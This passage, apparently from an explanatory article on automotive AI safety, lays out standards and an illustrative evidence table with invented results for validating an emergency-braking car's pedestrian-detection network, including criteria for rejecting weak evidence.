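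These rules cover only systems that do all of the driving, but makers of emergency braking that backs up a human driver can still use the same structure. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization have a wider scope. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

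Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposes linking a system's safety objectives to its network's performance measures. Pai notes that the guidance doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. The runway-sign calculation is an attempt to do so. Pai also holds that the training and test data must come from a well-defined and validated operational design domain (ODD), including abnormal and limiting inputs as well as normal ones.

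### The evidence table for the braking car

The table applies all of this to the emergency-braking car, using invented results. The last column gives the finding that should lead a reviewer to reject the evidence, even if the result looks good.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails in at most 0.5% of encounters | 600 real encounters from different streets and days, sampled in proportion to ordinary driving | No failures, upper bound 0.5% | Many encounters come from the same few drives, or developers have already tuned the network on them |
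| On wet nights, the network misses at most 7% of pedestrians per image | 10,000 rendered images and 200 random pairs | Estimate 3.5%, cautious upper bound 6.9% | The team chose pairs after seeing the synthetic results, or left out pairs that disagreed |
| At most one image in 1,000 causes a false detection | 5,000 independent real images | One false detection, upper bound 0.094% | The images are neighbouring frames, or few contain billboards, statues and other lookalikes |
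| The tests include every possible pair of listed conditions | Scenes from a formal input model | 100% of pairs | Accident reports mention a condition that is not on the list |
| The team has searched for failures beyond the list | 400 failures reported by a search with a trained generator | People confirmed 90, and the retrained network passed new images of the same kinds | Nobody checked the labels, or the safety case presents the result as a failure rate |
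| Runs of misses rarely prevent braking | Perception error model with importance sampling | One encounter in 2,000 | Recorded clips contain longer runs of misses than the model produces |
| The network never misses an unobstructed adult within 20 m on a dry street by day | No proof, because the network is too large for the verifier | Claim withdrawn | Another part of the safety case still relies on it |

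The second row passes by 0.1 percentage points. One more pedestrian missed only in the real image would reverse the result, so a careful reviewer would ask for more pairs before accepting it.

All the rows must also describe the same network, camera and ODD. If the developers retrain the network after the generator search, they can reuse the scene descriptions and rendered images, but they must rerun the tests because the earlier results are for the old network. They also need new real encounters if they used the old ones to choose the new version.
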